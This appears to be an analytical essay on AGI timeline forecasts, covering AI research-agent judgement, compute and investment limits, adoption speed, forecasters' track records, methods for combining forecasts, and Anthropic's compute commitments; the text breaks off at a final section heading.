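Judgement in open-ended research is harder to score, so Kirgis and colleagues asked people who already knew the answers to assess it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), they gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers, which the agents couldn't have seen in training. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome. The study covered only two cases, and the judges had written the human versions themselves. Still, METR later found that models designed no useful evaluations, which suggests the same weakness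 in deciding what is worth doing.

The other large gap is in learning, because models need far more examples than people do to pick up a skill. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues that closing this gap will probably take new methods. Developers can produce as much practice material as they want in mathematics and programming, since a computer can generate problems and keep only the answers it verifies. Nobody has a similarly easy way to produce practice at running a department or calming an angry client.

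People with short timelines reply that AI first needs to become good at only one job, AI research. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes Dwarkesh Patel's case that AI research resembles mathematics, because both reward persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and both produce checkable answers. In contests and well-defined mathematical problems, models went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. If AI research goes the same way, automated researchers could look for a method that learns as efficiently as people do.

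This reply is strong where a quick test can settle whether an idea works. Researchers can test a new learning method by training a model with it, but a convincing test may require a large training run. Choosing which of a thousand ideas deserves such a run takes the judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found to be weak in AI. Missing abilities are therefore a good reason to doubt that AI will do *all* cognitive work within two years, but a weaker reason to doubt that it will automate much of AI research, where abilities are improving fastest.

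### Chips, power and money

AI has improved partly because developers have spent much more on compute each year, and they can't keep increasing their spending forever. Hastings-Woodhouse, in *Why there’s so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, cites an Epoch estimate that developers could train a model in 2030 with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. By about then, a single cluster of chips might cost $1 trillion, which she thinks is probably close to the most the American economy could sustain. In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute, Toby Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

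Even forecasters with short timelines expect some slowing. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, which they later raised to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, the scenario's move from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow, which would delay those dates unless AI's contribution to research made up for it.

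A limit on inputs doesn't naturally imply a date five to ten years away. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that if compute grows quickly until about 2030 and slowly afterwards, the chance of a breakthrough in any one year should be highest before 2030 and lower after that. Someone who accepts this should put more weight on the next few years and on the distant future, and less on the years between. A median of 2033 might then be little more than the midpoint between two quite different outcomes.

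When Anthropic's Mythos appeared, Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the jump in its scores might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't repeat. METR has since ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the recent acceleration, which answers much of this worry.

Training runs are only one use of chips, though. Researchers also need them to test ideas, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave too little weight to this use. He borrows a model from Ryan Greenblatt:

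software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Research labour here includes work by AI. If AI doubles that labour while research compute stays fixed, progress becomes about 1.46 times as fast (2^0.55). To double the pace, the company would have to double its research compute as well. Tadepalli reasons that a company has a strong incentive to buy more compute to match when its researchers become more productive. Once he counts that extra compute, AI's own share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80 percent to below half.

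According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Under the formula, a twelvefold increase in research labour with no extra compute would speed up progress about 3.9 times, which is above METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3. Either the staff overestimate their gains, or much of the effect hasn't yet reached the test scores.

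Tadepalli's argument weakens the claim that AI can speed itself up without outside help, but it doesn't show that Anthropic will slow down soon. A company can shift chips from serving customers to research for a while before it needs new ones. METR's investigators found no significant bottleneck in compute or data, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. That is the most direct reply available to the argument from inputs, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether METR expects the existing chips to be enough for six months or five years.

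### Whether faster research compounds

Even if AI takes over most research and there are enough chips, the feedback loop may be too weak to keep progress accelerating. Naam estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger than it is now just to sustain itself.

Cunningham and colleagues were less pessimistic. In their central estimates, the loop has about 0.6 of the strength it needs. If Naam means strength in roughly the same sense, his estimate is between 0.1 and 0.2, and all the later effects of an initial improvement would add only 11 to 25 percent to it. The loop falls short in both calculations, but at 0.6 it could pass the threshold with modest changes in how useful AI is to researchers, while at Naam's estimate it would need something closer to a breakthrough.

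The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion by looking at costs. According to Noahpinion's summary, they find that AI progress has sped up, but each unit of progress now takes more research spending. They also fit an economic model of self-improvement to the data and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

People who expect a rapid take-off answer that automation will vastly increase the amount of research. Patel estimates that an AI working ten times as fast as a person, day and night, seven days a week, would do about 50 times as much work a week. A developer could also run many copies. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, replies that this confuses speed with ability. In the experiments he reviews, adding agents helps a group solve many problems sooner, but the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly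 and may stop altogether. He concedes that the data are limited and that better ways of dividing the work could change the result.

Naam also claimed in September that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating, which hasn't held up well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already tested several possible trend lines by how well each predicted held-back data. It reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, and credited reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. METR's later inspection of Anthropic also found acceleration, with scores rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

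Neither result shows that progress compounds. Reasoning models were a new technique, and a new technique can produce a one-time speedup. METR's figure is based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, and METR also reported that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. But the finding surprised well-informed people. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, had given such an acceleration about a 4 percent chance, and that Eli Lifland, one of his co-authors, moved his median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

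Weak feedback would prevent a jump from automated research to superintelligence within months, but it would not slow the ordinary pace of improvement. Noah Smith of the economics blog Noahpinion, who calls himself agnostic about an intelligence explosion, expects AI improving at that pace to become superhuman in most fields within "a fairly small number of years". Naam also expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology. Taken alone, the argument that feedback is weak favours a medium timeline over a short one and gives little support to dates like 2050.

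### How long adoption takes

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the best-known account of slow diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades. They distinguish four stages, in which researchers invent new AI methods, developers build products, people and firms decide to use those products, and organisations and laws adapt more slowly. Methods can improve very fast while the later stages move only as fast as people change how they work. The delays are longest where a mistake can injure someone, because hospitals and regulators want evidence from real use before they trust a system.

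Businesses are adopting AI steadily, but most have yet to start. The share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months on the same US Census Bureau survey question, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026. If the share kept rising by half a point a month, half of all firms would be using AI by about 2031. Adoption usually speeds up in the middle, so they may reach that point sooner. But the survey counts a firm with one AI user the same as a firm that has rebuilt its business around AI.

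Large companies have moved faster but have gained little from it so far. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey found that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. After Mythos set its record on METR's tests, Pethokoukis (2026) argued in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* that a new record wouldn't by itself persuade American companies to hand control to AI.

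AI's gains should reach users most easily in software, because programmers took up AI early and can distribute their work at almost no cost. Yet much of the gain is lost even there. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose research MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but the number of software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads didn't rise to match. This may be because people still have to review, test and approve what AI writes. It may also be that some of the extra code wasn't worth much, or that users have limited attention for new programs. Better models would help with reviewing and testing, but they can't give users more time.

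METR's experiment in early 2025, which found that experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, is now out of date. METR (2026) reported in February that, in a later round, developers from the original group took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4 percent less. The intervals for both estimates include zero effect. METR thinks the true gain could be much higher, since the experiment tended to miss the developers and tasks for which AI helps most. The evidence no longer supports the claim that AI slows good programmers down, but it doesn't establish a large speed-up either.

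Slow adoption in the past doesn't guarantee slow adoption of something much more capable. Noahpinion cites research on electrification and computer-controlled machinery in which a workplace's productivity rose very quickly once the technology was good enough to be worth installing. A national average can rise gradually even when many individual workplaces change suddenly. If AI becomes good enough in many occupations at around the same time, the Census trend will be a poor guide to what follows.

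The diffusion argument also has little bearing on AI developers. They can use a new model in their own research without persuading a cautious customer or waiting for a regulator, so slow adoption elsewhere needn't hold back AI capabilities.

*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that slow adoption could delay broad AI capability as well as its effects. Its premise is that nobody gets good at solving problems without problems to practise on, and that for most kinds of work the only way to get that practice is through slow, expensive experience in the real world. An AI confined to a data centre could therefore become superb at AI research but remain mediocre at diplomacy or running a factory. Firms that held back from using AI would also withhold the experience it needs to improve. The argument is much weaker for programming and mathematics, where models can practise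 inside a data centre.

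## How far timeline forecasts can be trusted and combined

Nobody has a record of predicting AGI correctly, because it hasn't arrived. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older predictions in which experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed. The same researchers noticed, from little data, that people tend to put AGI about 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked. Recent forecasters have also predicted nearer events, such as test scores and company revenue, and anyone can now compare those predictions with what happened.

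### Forecasters' records on nearer questions

In October 2026, Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* compared 18 months of AI progress with what superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders, the public and Todd himself had expected. Some of his predictions were formal, because he had joined the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel in August 2025. For his own predictions, he also checked whether the result fell inside the range he gave.

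| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% task horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
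| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it less, and company leaders mostly overestimated it slightly. Three of Todd's own formal forecasts fell within his range, and the other two greatly underestimated progress.

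AI's progress in mathematics surprised most forecasters. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI announced a solution to one of them in September 2026, but mathematicians have not yet validated it. Todd had given such a solution a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

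These misses in mathematics and programming are closer to one mistake than to two. Todd explains that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, and scores in both fields came in far above his forecasts. He expected METR's task horizon to reach 6 hours by the end of 2026, twice what most forecasters expected, and that forecast seems to be on track.

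Forecasts of AI progress have been too low on some benchmarks but accurate or too high on others, so it is too strong to say that almost everyone underestimated it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a survey about 2025 in which the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent and the result was 40.7 percent. Respondents were also about right on a test of AI research engineering, but 20 points too low on Cybench, which tests hacking. In a 2025 survey that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite, respondents predicted 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and the best model reached 81 percent.

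The superforecasters' caution looks more like a habit, because they also showed it in an earlier period. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, covers 38 resolved questions from 2022. Language models scored well above expectations on three tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading, and superforecasters had again underestimated progress the most.

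The AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027* differently. The scenario gives dated values for many quantities, so Lifland and Kokotajlo could calculate how fast each was changing relative to its predictions. A multiplier of 1 means that a quantity is changing as fast as predicted, and 0.5 means half as fast. Averages across categories ranged from 58 to 66 percent of the predicted pace, the basis for their figure of 65 percent. When they averaged the 15 individual predictions instead, the mean was 75 percent and the median 84. Seven of the 15 were about compute, which had grown mostly on schedule, and they thought compute deserved less weight than what developers were getting out of it.

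Other choices also affected the grade. METR's 80 percent horizon was advancing at either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace, depending on which of two curves the graders used. There were two curves because the graph they originally published contained an error. The scenario also got a low mark for its prediction of how much AI speeds up research. In a reply on Second Thoughts, the graders said this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of where AI stood in early 2025, not because they had concluded that progress since then was slow. In a comment on the AI Futures Project blog, they called the grade arguably too harsh.

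Todd estimates that overall progress since *AI 2027* was published has been 70 to 90 percent as fast as the scenario predicted, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts he looked at. Revenue has exceeded the forecast. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would have annual revenue of $38 billion by September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

This is a good record, but it covers the less controversial part of the scenario. People mainly dispute *AI 2027*'s account of AI systems taking over AI research during 2027 and becoming superintelligent within months. Predicting 2025 well doesn't show that this will happen. Lifland and Kokotajlo themselves expected that even at the end of 2026, it would be hard to be highly confident about whether a take-off would happen in 2027.

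Nathan Benaich's State of AI Report (2026) has a longer record. Each year it makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition grades them. Of the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48 percent, or 57 percent if partial hits count as half. The authors grade their own predictions, but they publish a reason for every verdict and never edit the original wording.

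A coin toss is an unfair comparison for the 57 percent, since most of the predictions named unusual events, such as a particular takeover collapsing. But the predictions came without probabilities, so a reader can't tell how likely the forecasters thought the events were. A hit rate of 48 percent would be excellent if they thought the events 20 percent likely, and poor if they thought them 80 percent likely.

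Most of the misses were errors of timing. In 2018 the authors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the American trade war with China. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. *2025 in AI predictions* records a forecaster who gave a 60 percent chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. That didn't happen, but about nine months later OpenAI claimed that one had. Such errors matter much more to an investor who has to repay a loan in the meantime than to someone who only wants to know where the technology is heading.

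The forecast "AGI 2027" can't be proved wrong because it doesn't define what would count as AGI. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists it with eight other open forecasts, most of them specific. One is that an autonomous AI team will beat human-led research on models, given equal time and compute. The report's rules require a named event, a threshold and a deadline. "AGI 2027" has no threshold, so the authors will have to choose one when they grade it, after they already know what happened.

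*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), by a reader of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, handled this better. It reviews eight major predictions from the essay, which also predicted AGI by 2027. Three are marked as on track, and the prediction that open-source models would fade is marked as clearly wrong. The other four are open or too early to grade. The grader also states in advance what evidence would change each verdict.

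### Why success on benchmarks may not carry over

People have tested forecasting skill mostly over short periods. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted them 60 days ahead. A forecast of AGI in 2038 covers a period more than ten times as long. AI forecasters don't solve this problem. One won the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, but the contest's questions had to resolve within a single season.

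Practice on short questions doesn't seem to help people agree on long ones either. Sarma and colleagues note that in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured discussion. There is no evidence on how much weight to give AI researchers' understanding of the technology and superforecasters' understanding of forecasting for a question like this.

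Forecasters must also estimate the time between a test score and the event that matters. Suppose that in 2025 a forecaster expected models to reach 97 percent on FrontierMath in 2030, and AGI to follow three years later, in 2033. Models got close to that score in 2026. If the forecaster was right about the three-year gap, AGI should now arrive in 2029. If the test was a poorer sign of general ability than the forecaster thought, the date could stay at 2033 or move later. The early score shows that the forecaster underestimated progress on the test, but not how long the gap will be.

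Past errors have gone in both directions. An older analysis published by Open Philanthropy looked at a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes and found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in compute, publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Todd reports that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. But he had also assumed a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new mathematical ideas, and that gap turned out to be much narrower than he thought. So it would be a mistake to ignore forecasters' error on benchmarks, or to simply move their AGI dates earlier by the same amount.

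Some scores partly reflect preparation for the test. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 filled in a missing answer option on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, 57 percent of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions in training. They also report that the version of Llama 4 Meta submitted to a public leaderboard was tuned for conversation and differed substantially from the model it released. Forecasts of such scores are therefore partly forecasts of how hard developers will try to raise them.

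Even honest scores are hard to combine, because a system that outperforms people in 80 percent of fields could be close to AGI or far from it, depending on how difficult the remaining 20 percent are.

### Company leaders and the money forecasts attract

Company leaders have an advantage in knowing what their unreleased models can do. They also gain from announcing an early date, which helps attract investors and staff. Todd's comparison suggests that so far the advantage has roughly offset the resulting bias. He says that when leaders promised something within six months, anyone who expected it in six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

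The rule of thumb that things take one to three times as long as promised is meant for short promises. If it also applied to a promise of AGI in two years, AGI would arrive in two to six years. That covers the end of the short range and the start of the medium one, so trusting company leaders' forecasts after correcting them this way doesn't settle which timeline to plan for.

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes Anthropic as the only AI company with an official AGI date, as far as its author knew. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The author was sceptical, but the prediction has a date and a description that outsiders can debate. At Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei predicted Nobel-level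 performance in several fields within one to two years. Sarma and colleagues say he was reaffirming his timeline, but the new window begins around when the old one ends.

A forecast can also help make itself come true. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, became a plan for the whole chip industry. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the predicted pace. A forecast of early AGI can work the same way. Investors who believe the forecast pay for more chips, and developers use the chips to train better models, which make the forecast look more credible.

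A rough calculation suggests that a bold forecast would bring AGI forward only modestly by attracting investment. Sarma and colleagues report that the compute used to train the leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. If a forecast persuaded investors to double a developer's budget, and the extra money bought chips at the same price, the developer would reach any given amount of compute about five or six months sooner. Investors' confidence matters more for sustaining the growth, because if budgets stopped rising, further growth would have to come from better chips and longer training runs. A loss of confidence could therefore delay AGI by more than a burst of enthusiasm would bring it forward.

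Companies' spending on AI is weaker evidence for short timelines than it looks. The companies that invest the most are often the ones that predict the earliest dates, so their spending doesn't independently confirm their forecasts. Some may spend because they fear a rival will build advanced AI first, even if they doubt that anyone will build it soon.

### RAND's ranking of the signals

Sarma and colleagues rank six kinds of evidence by how robust they are.

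| Signal | Robustness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute | High | Compute is necessary for ability but doesn't guarantee it |
| Capital investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
| The general move towards earlier dates | High | Definitions vary and the people asked aren't representative |
| Continued gains from scaling up models and data | Medium | The pattern could break if methods change |
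| Forecasts of a specific year | Low | No track record, and small changes in assumptions move the date a lot |
| Forecasts of economic effects | Low | Economists and technologists don't agree on how AI will spread |

"Robust" here means that a signal is consistent and independent of other signals. Sarma and colleagues state that the ratings don't measure how well a signal predicts a date, so an investor who accepts every "high" in the table still can't use the ratings to decide whether to plan for 2028 or 2036.

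The "high" rating for capital investment seems generous, given the circularity that the same report describes. Spending on data centres is very large and easy to observe, but it isn't independent of the forecasts. The "high" rating for earlier dates has a similar but smaller problem. Surveys, prediction markets and compute models all now give earlier dates, but the people behind them read the same papers and often know one another, so they could all be wrong in the same direction.

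RAND's report also calls the choice between 2027 and 2030 "a distinction of limited operational consequence". That may be right for a defence ministry that has to prepare for both, but it is wrong for a borrower who has to repay a two-year loan from AI revenue, or for a legislature whose next law will take effect in 2029.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

If no single date deserves much trust, a planner could consider a wide range of dates. In his Forethought essay, Toby Ord recommends "broad timelines" rather than short or long ones, with probability spread from the next few years to many decades from now.

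Ord gives two reasons against narrow forecasts. The first is that well-informed people disagree, and someone with a narrow forecast has to believe there is almost no chance that the others see things more clearly. When two equally well-informed people disagree, each is right about half the time. Many of the experts also come from different fields, and no one person can judge all their evidence. Ord's second reason is that the experts themselves are much less certain than their reputations suggest.

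A good example is the distribution that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, held in spring 2026, which Ord sets out. It dates from before November, when the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier.

| | Kokotajlo | Ord |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress |
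| 10% chance by | 2027 | About 2029 |
| Median | 2030 | 2038 |
| 90% chance by | Some time after 2050 | About 2126 |

Kokotajlo's most likely single year was 2028, yet he gave only a 27 percent chance that the event would have happened by then. Ord also divides Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential term, which puts 28 percent in the current term, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after that and 24 percent later. Anyone who planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would have a 65 percent chance of being wrong. Ord thinks a sensible policymaker who heard this would conclude that Kokotajlo had no idea when it would happen, and that this conclusion would summarize the forecast better than "four years".

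Disagreement among forecasters is the strongest reason for uncertainty when they have all seen the same evidence. METR's investigators spent 11 weeks with internal data that outsiders can't see, and they can reasonably narrow their forecasts if the data justify it. The rest of us have to decide how far to trust them, so much of our uncertainty remains.

Ord makes a good case that timelines should be wide, but his argument doesn't establish how much of the probability belongs in the next few years. He gives about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years of spring 2026. Kokotajlo's median implies a better than even chance of the event he forecasts within the same period. The two events differ, which explains some of the gap, but a person buying a chip that has to pay for itself over five years would act very differently on one in five than on better than even.

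### Mixing two views

Ord suggests that you could do a lot worse than to combine several experts' distributions into one. The usual way is a mixture, in which each view gets a weight and the probabilities are a weighted average:

P = *w* × P₁ + (1 − *w*) × P₂.

In this example with invented figures, an early view gives an even chance of arrival in under two years, and a late view gives an even chance that it takes more than ten years or never happens.

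| | Under two years | Two to ten years | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early view | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Late view | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| Equal weights | 27.5% | 42.5% | 30% |
| Three quarters on the early view | 38.75% | 41.25% | 20% |
| Three quarters on the late view | 16.25% | 43.75% | 40% |

This is different from averaging the dates. The early view's median is two years and the late view's is ten, which average to six. Someone who planned for year six would ignore a 27.5 percent chance that AI arrives in the next two years and a 30 percent chance that it takes more than ten. The choice of weights has little effect on the chance of arrival between two and ten years, which stays between 40 and 45 percent, but it can move the chance of arrival in under two years anywhere from 5 to 50 percent.

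Two forecasts can be combined only if they are about the same event. Kokotajlo's distribution is about AI's ability and Ord's is about its effects on the world, so a mixture of the two would not be a forecast of either. The expert panel's date of 2050 also needs adjusting before it can go into a mixture, because it leaves out the chance that AGI never comes.

The obvious objection to averaging is that even one uninformed person can change the result a lot. Suppose a third person, who hasn't followed AI for years, gives 1 percent to under two years, 9 percent to two to ten years and 90 percent to later or never. With equal weights, the chance of arrival in under two years falls from 27.5 to about 19 percent, and the chance of a late arrival or none rises from 30 to 50 percent.

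The Brier score is one way to compare forecasts. For each period, it squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for the period in which AI arrived, 0 for the others), then adds up the squares. A perfect score is zero and the worst possible is two.

| Score if AI arrives in | Under two years | Two to ten years | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early view | 0.42 | 0.62 | 1.22 |
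| Late view | 1.36 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Equal mixture of the two | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Equal mixture with the uninformed third person | 1.01 | 0.76 | 0.38 |

The mixture of the two informed views is never the worst forecast, and it beats both views if AI arrives in two to ten years. It protects a planner who can't tell which view is right. Adding the third person worsens the score in two of the three cases and improves it in the other only because the uninformed guess happened to be right. The objection therefore holds against averaging everyone who has an opinion. But Ord's argument is about informed, thoughtful people, and it doesn't require giving everyone else the same weight.

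Weights can also be updated on evidence, so that forecasters who are repeatedly surprised lose influence, however confident they sound. Suppose an event happens that forecasters with the early view had given a 60 percent chance and those with the late view had given 20 percent. Equal weights should then become 75 and 25 percent, since 60 is three times 20. If neither group changes its own forecast, the combined chance of arrival in under two years rises from 27.5 to 38.75 percent.

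Weighting forecasters by their record requires them to state their predictions in advance, and those predictions don't always match their timelines. Kokotajlo, who is known for early dates, had given only about a 4 percent chance to an acceleration like the one METR found at Anthropic. The finding supports early dates, but it doesn't count as a correct prediction by him. Weights should also account for shared evidence, such as the single METR report behind many of the changes of mind in November.

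Sarma and colleagues advise planners to identify the theory of progress behind each forecast and test their plans against each theory, rather than average the forecasts. One theory might be, for example, that more compute will be enough, and another that researchers still need new methods. If a plan works under all the theories, the planner doesn't need to weight them. If it works under one and fails under another, the planner still has to weight them by deciding how likely each is.

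Choosing who counts as informed is a matter of judgement, and a person who is sure that AI is coming soon will be tempted to count only those who agree. It helps somewhat to check how much the choice changes the result. If a reasonable person could put anywhere from a quarter to three quarters of the weight on the early view, the chance of arrival in under two years lies between about 16 and 39 percent. An official who would act on a 10 percent chance can therefore act without settling the weights, but an investor who would sell only if the chance were above 30 percent still has to decide how much weight to give the early view.

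## How AI developers decide how much computing capacity to buy

In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel there was a 90 percent chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He meant Nobel-level AI working in very large numbers. He had a hunch, about 50-50, that it would take one to two years, or maybe one to three. Yet by his own account Anthropic was spending somewhat less on compute than some of its rivals. Patel asked why, since such an AI could do work worth trillions of dollars. Amodei's caution seemed to him better suited to someone with a longer timeline.

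Amodei replied that he is fairly sure when the technology will arrive but much less sure when customers will pay for it. He thought the revenue might come one or two years later, or conceivably five, though he was sceptical of five. He expects a delay because of the usual obstacles to adoption. For example, a new drug needs testing and approval, and even a coding tool has to pass legal and security checks at a large company.

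Because of the lag between a capability's arrival and customers paying for it at scale, the timeline for revenue is longer than the timeline for capability. Suppose a developer estimates a 50 percent chance that the capability arrives within two years and, independently, a 50 percent chance that customers pay for it at scale within a year of its arrival. The chance that both happen is 25 percent.

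Patel objected that the owner of such an AI doesn't have to wait for cautious customers, because the AI could start its own companies or do AI research. This would shorten the lag, but probably not to zero. An AI-run drug company would still need clinical trials, and research brings in no money to pay for chips until someone buys the resulting model.

### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

The lag matters because developers order capacity long before they use it. Amodei said it takes a year or two to build or reserve a data centre. In October 2026, Anthropic gave a similar figure, 12 to 18 months, in its S-1, the prospectus a company files before it sells shares to the American public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists the main contracts and how Anthropic could get out of them.

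| Supplier | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion | Five-year leases, starting in 2026 and 2027 | Only if there is a default |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | To July 2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

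Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon a minimum amount even if it uses little of their computing capacity, but its customers have made few commitments to it. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice.

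At the end of June, Anthropic's customers had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic's own minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, were $265.6 billion, or about $25 for every dollar its customers had committed. The company has been trying to narrow this gap by offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts they can't cancel.

### The growth arithmetic

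At the start of 2026 Anthropic had annualised revenue of about $10 billion, after growing roughly tenfold in each of the two previous years. If revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. If it grew fivefold a year, it would reach $250 billion at the end of 2027. If tenfold growth continued but started a year late, revenue at the end of 2027 would be $100 billion.

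Amodei considered what would happen if he trusted the tenfold growth trend and bought $1 trillion of compute a year, starting at the end of 2027. Because such contracts last about five years, he would be committing to spend $5 trillion. He said the company would go bankrupt even with revenue of $800 billion. If revenue grew fivefold instead of tenfold, the company would be short by $750 billion a year, and if the tenfold growth came a year late, it would be short by $900 billion.

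Few people would argue for buying that much, so comparing smaller orders is more useful. In Amodei's simplified model, half of a developer's compute serves customers and the other half trains new models. In his example, $50 billion of serving capacity supports $150 billion of revenue, so each dollar spent on total compute supports up to $1.50 of revenue. The table combines that ratio with the growth figures to show annual revenue minus the cost of compute, in billions of dollars, ignoring other costs.

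| Compute bought per year | Customers want $1 trillion | Customers want $250 billion | Customers want $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 0 | −750 | −900 |
| $300 billion | +150 | −50 | −200 |
| $100 billion | +50 | +50 | 0 |

The developer that buys $300 billion makes the most money if demand grows tenfold, although it turns away more than half of its potential sales. It loses money in both of the slower cases. The developer that buys $100 billion never loses money but gives up $100 billion a year if demand is high. Better margins would make the larger order more attractive. If each dollar of compute supported $2.08 of revenue, as Anthropic reported for the second quarter of 2026, the $300 billion order would make a profit of $324 billion in the best case. The losses in the slower cases would stay the same because the developer would have too few customers.

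Amodei's argument is therefore a sound reason not to order as much capacity as the most optimistic forecast would justify, but it doesn't establish how much a developer should buy between $100 billion and $300 billion. Amodei may also be slightly too pessimistic about the slower cases, since a developer with spare chips could rent them out or use them to train a better model. But if demand for AI is lower than expected across the industry, other developers will have spare chips too, and rents will be low.

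### Anthropic's shortage

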